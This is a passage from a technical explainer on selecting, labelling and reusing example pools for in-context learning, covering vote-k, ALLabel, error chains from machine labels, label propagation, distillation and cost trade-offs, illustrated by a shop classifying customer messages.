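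| DBPedia | 77.6% | 87.1% | 89.8% | 93.4% |
| RTE | 50.4% | 54.3% | 51.5% | 55.5% |

Across ten tasks, choosing which examples to label with vote-k scored an average of 5.8 points higher than choosing them at random when 18 were labelled, and 5.2 points higher when 100 were. On six of the tasks, 18 examples chosen by vote-k gave better results than 100 chosen at random.

With 100 labels, the gain from vote-k depended on retrieving nearest neighbours. On SST-5, nearest neighbours from the vote-k pool gave 53.0%, while demonstrations drawn at random from the same pool gave 41.6%, only slightly better than the 40.6% from a randomly chosen pool. On a dialogue task, random draws from the vote-k pool did 8 points worse than random draws from a random pool. A pool built to cover many kinds of input contains unusual items, which help the few queries that resemble them but represent the other queries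 poorly.

Step 4 takes most of the computation. A version that skips the language model and labels the items with the highest scores was more than ten times faster and lost only 1.1 to 1.2 points on three tasks. Selection mattered more when the queries came from a different source than the pool. On a set of online comments that people had marked as toxic or not, vote-k's gain was 5.5 points when the sources matched and 9.9 when the queries and pool concerned different demographic groups.

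These gains come from old models, and on a commonsense task vote-k's advantage fell from 7.5 points with GPT-Neo to 2.6 with GPT-3. Bai, Miao and colleagues (2026) retested vote-k in *VERB-ICL*, using GPT-4o-mini on six tasks that involve extracting information from text or translating requests into formal queries. With the same retriever for both, vote-k averaged 39.8 and random selection 38.7 at 16 labels. At 64 labels, they averaged 50.6 and 50.7. Simple clustering did better, averaging 42.1 at 16 labels and 51.7 at 64.

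Bai and colleagues' own method compares words instead of whole texts. For every word in the unlabelled pool, it finds the most similar word in the chosen examples, and it keeps adding the text that raises the total similarity most. This scored 45.0 and 53.6. They then had the model label each chosen item using the others as demonstrations, and wherever it made a mistake, GPT-4.1 wrote a note explaining how to handle such cases. Adding these notes to the examples raised the scores to 46.6 and 56.0 without more human labels. Comparing whole texts should be less of a handicap in plain classification, but none of the six tasks is of that kind.

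### Filling the gaps around each query

In *ALLabel*, Chen, Shi and colleagues (2025) designed a method for selecting which items to label when the unlabelled items are also the queries. The method divides a budget of M labels into three parts and ranks neighbours with BM25.

1. A fifth of the budget goes on variety. The method starts with the text that is least similar to the rest on average, then repeatedly adds the text that is farthest from everything chosen so far.
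2. Three fifths go to texts that would be good neighbours for many queries. Every text serves as a query and ranks the others. A text earns one point for each query that ranks it in the top three, half a point for fourth place, a third for fifth, and so on, down to nothing below place 3M/5. People label the texts with the most points.
3. The last fifth goes to queries that still lack a close labelled neighbour. The method finds these queries and repeats step 2, counting only their points.

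In a test of the method, GPT-4o extracted details such as temperatures and solvents from scientific texts, with three demonstrations per query. The table gives F1 scores for three datasets.

| Dataset | 10 labels, random | 10 labels, ALLabel | 30 labels, random | 30 labels, ALLabel | 60 labels, random | 60 labels, ALLabel | Every text labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Porous materials (696 texts) | 83.2 | 87.8 | 86.9 | 91.5 | 89.6 | 93.3 | 94.4 |
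| General materials (549 texts) | 75.0 | 78.6 | 76.7 | 83.4 | 80.8 | 84.8 | 85.8 |
| Chemical reactions (498 texts) | 80.7 | 86.0 | 82.9 | 86.8 | 85.3 | 89.7 | 90.8 |

ALLabel scored within two points of the last column with 35, 50 and 40 labels, while random selection needed about 175, 169 and 135. Removing step 2 lowered the score most, from 93.3 to 90.2 on the first dataset with 60 labels.

ALLabel used labels for 5 to 9% of each dataset, but that share probably depends on the dataset's size, because the number of labels needed should depend mainly on how many different kinds of text there are. An archive of 20,000 similar messages may need a much smaller share. The method also assumes that all the queries are available in advance. This is true of an archive, but a new kind of complaint that arrives next month may have no useful labelled neighbour.

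Selected items make a bad test set because they were chosen to be untypical. The shop should therefore set aside a random sample of, say, 200 messages, have the clerks label them, and keep them out of the pool.

### When machine labels join the pool

Once the model has labelled some messages, the shop can add them to the pool, which gives later queries closer neighbours without more human labelling. But because of the copying effect, a wrong machine label can lead the model to mislabel the next similar message, which then joins the pool with its wrong label.

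Suppose 100 customers write almost the same message about a late parcel and ask for their money back, so the right label is "refund". The pool starts with the four messages from the earlier example, and the shop adds each new message to it as soon as the model labels it. The model gives the first message the label of its nearest neighbour, and gives each later message the majority label among its neighbours.

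| Message | Labels of its three nearest neighbours | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | B "delivery", D "refund", A "refund" | "delivery", copied from B |
| 2 | message 1 "delivery", B "delivery", D "refund" | "delivery", by two to one |
| 3 | messages 1 and 2 "delivery", B "delivery" | "delivery", unanimously |
| 4 to 100 | three earlier messages, all "delivery" | "delivery", unanimously |

All 100 wrong labels come from one mistake. If the machine labels had stayed out of the pool, every message would have had the neighbours B, D and A, and the majority label would always have been "refund". A human label on message 1 would also have prevented the chain, because message 2 would then have had two "refund" neighbours and passed on the right label. This is why it helps to have people label the centres of large clusters.

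Correcting message 1 later isn't enough, because a new message could still have messages 2, 3 and 4 as its neighbours, all labelled "delivery". The shop should record which neighbours were in the prompt for each machine label, so that when a clerk corrects one label, the shop can rerun every message that depended on it.

A confidence filter can stop a chain of errors only at its start, because by message 3 the neighbours agree and the model will probably be confident. *Scaling Laws for Many-Shot In-Context Learning with Self-Generated Annotations* (Gu, Zou and colleagues, 2025) tested such a filter with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o. The model read 16 human-labelled examples, labelled a large unlabelled set and rated its confidence in each answer. Only the 10% of labels with the highest confidence ratings could become demonstrations.

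With the filter, machine-labelled demonstrations beat the 16 human-labelled ones on all but one task, where they tied. Without it, they did worse than the human-labelled ones in 20 of 32 settings. On Banking-77, GPT-4o-mini's score rose from 61.5% to 78.0% with no human labels. That gain is somewhat inflated because Gu and colleagues report the best result from several prompt sizes, on only 200 test items.

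On classification tasks, accuracy typically peaked at 500 to 1,000 machine-labelled demonstrations and then declined. With human labels it kept improving past that point, so the decline came from accumulated errors and not from the length of the prompt. Gu and colleagues also tried labelling in rounds, using each round's labels to help produce the next. When each round took only the items most similar to those already labelled, the demonstrations became uniform and biased the answers. To avoid this, at least half of each round had to come from elsewhere in the data, and 80% usually worked best. With this mix, labelling in rounds raised accuracy by 0.5 to 5 points on five classification tasks.

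Wrong labels sometimes do little harm. *Linear-Time Demonstration Selection for In-Context Learning via Gradient Estimation* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-LLM-7B scored about 89.5% on SST-2 whether the demonstrations had true, machine-made or random labels. As in the experiments on random labels described earlier, a model that already knows the task can largely ignore the labels it is shown. Wrong labels are more likely to do harm when the model doesn't already understand what the labels mean, which is also when it needs a labelled pool.

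The shop can use the random sample of human labels to estimate the overall accuracy of its machine labels and to choose a confidence threshold. If the model is right on 85% of 200 sampled messages, the standard error is about 2.5 percentage points. But a chain of 100 wrong labels is only 0.5% of the archive, and a random sample of 200 messages would include none of them 37% of the time. To find such chains, the shop can cluster the machine-labelled messages and have a clerk check one or two from each cluster.

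A person can also approve each label before it enters the pool. *AnnoABSA* (2026) presents a tool in which a model suggests labels to an annotator who is marking which features of a product a review praises or criticises. The pool contains only human-annotated items and grows as the work goes on. Retrieved examples led to better suggestions than random ones in every configuration tested.

### Spreading labels over a graph

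Label propagation does most of the labelling without the language model, by linking similar items in a graph and passing labels along the links. *From Cross-Task Examples to In-Task Prompts* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses it for a new task with no labels, starting from a different task that has 10,000 labelled examples.

1. Link each item to its 20 most similar items, separately for the old task and the new one.
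2. Give each item additional vectors that combine the embeddings of its neighbours and its neighbours' neighbours. Some are plain sums, and others come from small graph networks with random, untrained weights. These describe an item's surroundings as well as its text.
3. For each of 100 items from the new task, find the most similar examples from the old task, averaging the cosine similarities of the ordinary and additional vectors. Show these to the language model and record its answer.
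4. Build a second graph in which each node is a question joined to one of its possible answers. Link similar nodes from different questions, and mark the nodes of one question as rivals, since only one can be right.
5. Train a small graph network on the 100 machine-labelled items, and use it to answer the other 400. The language model does not run in this step.
6. Use all 500 items as a pool, and retrieve neighbours from it for new queries as usual.

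The table gives GPT-3.5's accuracy with four demonstrations. MedMCQA contains medical exam questions, Social-i-QA contains questions about social situations, and Financial Phrasebank contains financial news sentences labelled by sentiment.

| Task | Zero-shot | Examples from the old task | Pool with spread labels | Pool with human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 74.6% | 79.6% | 82.6% | 83.2% |
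| MedMCQA | 49.6% | 53.6% | 62.0% | 61.6% |
| SciQ | 91.2% | 94.0% | 94.2% | 96.4% |
| Social-i-QA | 74.0% | 72.6% | 74.6% | 77.2% |
| Financial Phrasebank | 57.5% | 94.4% | 77.2% | 91.2% |

On the first four tasks, the spread labels worked almost as well as human labels. They failed on Financial Phrasebank, the only task in the table with the same label options for every item. On that task, GPT-3.5 scored 17 points higher when shown news-topic examples from the old task than when shown examples with spread labels. The problem was the spreading, because accuracy was still only 78.4% when people provided the 100 starting labels. Llama 2 13B scored 86.2% with spread labels on the same task, against 87.2% with human labels, so the effect of the errors also depends on the model.

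A graph spreads errors for the same reason a chain of neighbours does. *Rethinking Label Consistency of In-Context Learning* describes in-context learning as a form of label propagation and argues that its error depends on how consistent the labels of similar items are. In sentiment classification, similar sentences often have different labels, so the links between them can pass on the wrong label.

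The pipeline also needs a suitable old task. Chen and colleagues used the one that had worked best for each new task in earlier tests, which a team without labels can't run. Using more examples from another task can also lower accuracy. On MedMCQA, Llama 2 13B scored 39.4% with one such example and 25.6% with four. The graph saves little time when there are few items to label. Labelling 400 items and answering 500 test questions took 3.4 minutes with the graph and 3.6 when the language model did all the labelling. With 1,600 items to label, the times were 4.9 and 8.4 minutes.

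### Using similar unlabelled items as context

In *Semantic Homogeneity As Demonstration*, Chen, Pan and Tsang (2026) use a small labelled set to help sort unlabelled items into clusters of similar meaning. The language model then receives a whole cluster at once, with no labelled examples in the prompt, and labels every item using the others as context. *In Context Semi-Supervised Learning* (Fan, Rosu and colleagues, 2026) gives some theoretical support for the idea by showing that transformers can learn from unlabelled items in a prompt when a few labelled ones accompany them.

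Chen and colleagues also tried adding a provisional label, such as a smaller model's guess, to each item as a hint. Across eight datasets and two language models, the hints often made the results worse when a batch mixed different kinds of items, because the hints were often wrong. When the items in a batch were similar, the hints were more accurate but helped little.

Batching saves tokens because one instruction covers many items and the prompt needs no demonstrations. But if the model misreads what a cluster is about, it may mislabel every item in the batch, as the shop's chain did.

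### Training a smaller model on the labels

The labels can also be used to train a model that needs no prompt. *LLMAAA* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) combined 100 human labels with 500 from ChatGPT to train BERT, a small encoder, to find names in Chinese and English text and to classify the relationship between two people.

1. People label 100 items, which serve both as ChatGPT's example pool and as a check on training.
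2. ChatGPT labels 50 items. For the two name-finding tasks, each prompt contains the five nearest of the 100 human-labelled items.
3. BERT trains on these labels and picks the 50 items it is least sure about. ChatGPT labels those, and the cycle repeats until there are 500 machine labels.
4. During training, a machine-labelled item counts more if learning from it also lowers BERT's error on the 100 human-labelled items, and not at all if it raises that error.

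Retrieved examples raised the F1 of ChatGPT's labels for names from 49.6 to 70.7 on Chinese and from 55.7 to 81.3 on English. They helped little with relationships, so Zhang and colleagues used written descriptions of the labels for those instead.

Averaged over the three tasks, BERT reached an F1 of 79.2, compared with 75.3 for its teacher, ChatGPT. BERT scored 75.1 when trained on the 100 human labels alone, and 75.3 with machine labels for 500 randomly chosen items. The machine labels therefore helped mainly because BERT was used to select which items to label.

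A student can be more accurate than its teacher when the teacher's mistakes are scattered. If the teacher labels 80% of refund requests correctly and errs at random on the rest, a student that learns the usual label for such messages gets them all right. But if the teacher always mislabels refund requests that mention a late parcel, the student learns the mistake. The student's lead shrank as teachers improved, and on Chinese names it was 27 points over GPT-3, 3.3 over ChatGPT and 1.2 over GPT-4. Compared with a current model, a small student's main advantage is probably its lower price.

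### Four ways to use the finished pool

Once the shop has a pool of labelled messages it trusts, it can label new ones by showing a language model their nearest neighbours, taking a vote among those neighbours, training a small classifier on embeddings, or fine-tuning a model.

| Route | Accuracy | Work per new item | Adding or correcting a label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbours in the prompt | Usually the best with few labels | An embedding, a search and a language model call | Takes effect on the next query |
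| Neighbour vote | Good where topic decides the label, poor on sentiment | An embedding and a search | Takes effect on the next query |
| Small classifier on embeddings | Between the vote and the language model in most cases | An embedding and a few sums | Quick retraining |
| Fine-tuned model | Often the best with many labels | One run of a model, usually a small one | Slower retraining and a new test |

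The most accurate method depends mainly on the number of labels. In tests by Su and colleagues, fine-tuning a smaller model needed 800 labels on one task and 1,000 on another to match in-context learning with at most 100. *Detecting Churn Intent in Customer Chatbots* (2026) reviews comparisons that are more favourable to fine-tuning. On average, fine-tuned models matched prompted ones with about 100 labels, though some two-class tasks needed thousands. In one case with 189 labels, logistic regression on embeddings beat every zero-shot language model it was compared with. Prompts containing labelled neighbours would have been a stronger baseline than zero-shot prompts, so that result doesn't show which method is better for a team that already has a labelled pool.

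When there were more labelled examples than a prompt could hold, full fine-tuning gave the highest accuracy in most of the tests by Bertsch and colleagues. A neighbour vote matched GPT-4o-mini on news topics but scored 20 points lower on film reviews, so whether it is a good choice depends more on the task than on the number of labelled examples.

At the rate worked out earlier for gpt-6-astra-law, including 20 short neighbours with each message costs about $110 for the shop's 20,000 old messages. That is cheap enough that the shop should choose its method by accuracy. A service receiving a million messages a month would pay about $5,480 a month for the neighbours alone. Valdes Gonzalez (2026), in *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification*, found that fine-tuned encoders of the BERT family matched and often beat zero- and few-shot prompting, at a tenth to a hundredth of the cost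 and delay.

Teams can also use a small model first and send only the doubtful cases to a language model. In one comparison that *Detecting Churn Intent in Customer Chatbots* reviews, the best language models scored about 8 F1 points above a classifier on embeddings, but the classifier was 56 times faster. Sending only the classifier's uncertain cases to the language model came within about 2% of the language model's accuracy in half the time. *Best of Both Worlds* (2026) reports a score of 97.5% for a fine-tuned RoBERTa whose least confident cases go to GPT-3.5, at 4.4% of the inference cost of using GPT-3.5 for everything. The shop could do the same, including neighbours in the prompts for the doubtful messages and choosing the confidence cut-off on its 200 held-out labels.

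The methods differ most when labels change. If the shop adds the label "damaged", a clerk can label a few such messages and add the name to the instruction, and the language model can use the new label on the next query. A vote among neighbours needs only the labelled examples. A trained model must be retrained, and a handful of new examples among thousands may barely affect it. For the same reason, one wrong label has little effect on a trained model, but in a prompt it can decide the answer for every message that resembles it. A shop whose rules change often is therefore better off using neighbours, provided that someone checks the examples added to the pool. When the labels have been stable for months and the volume is high, the pool can be used to train a small model.
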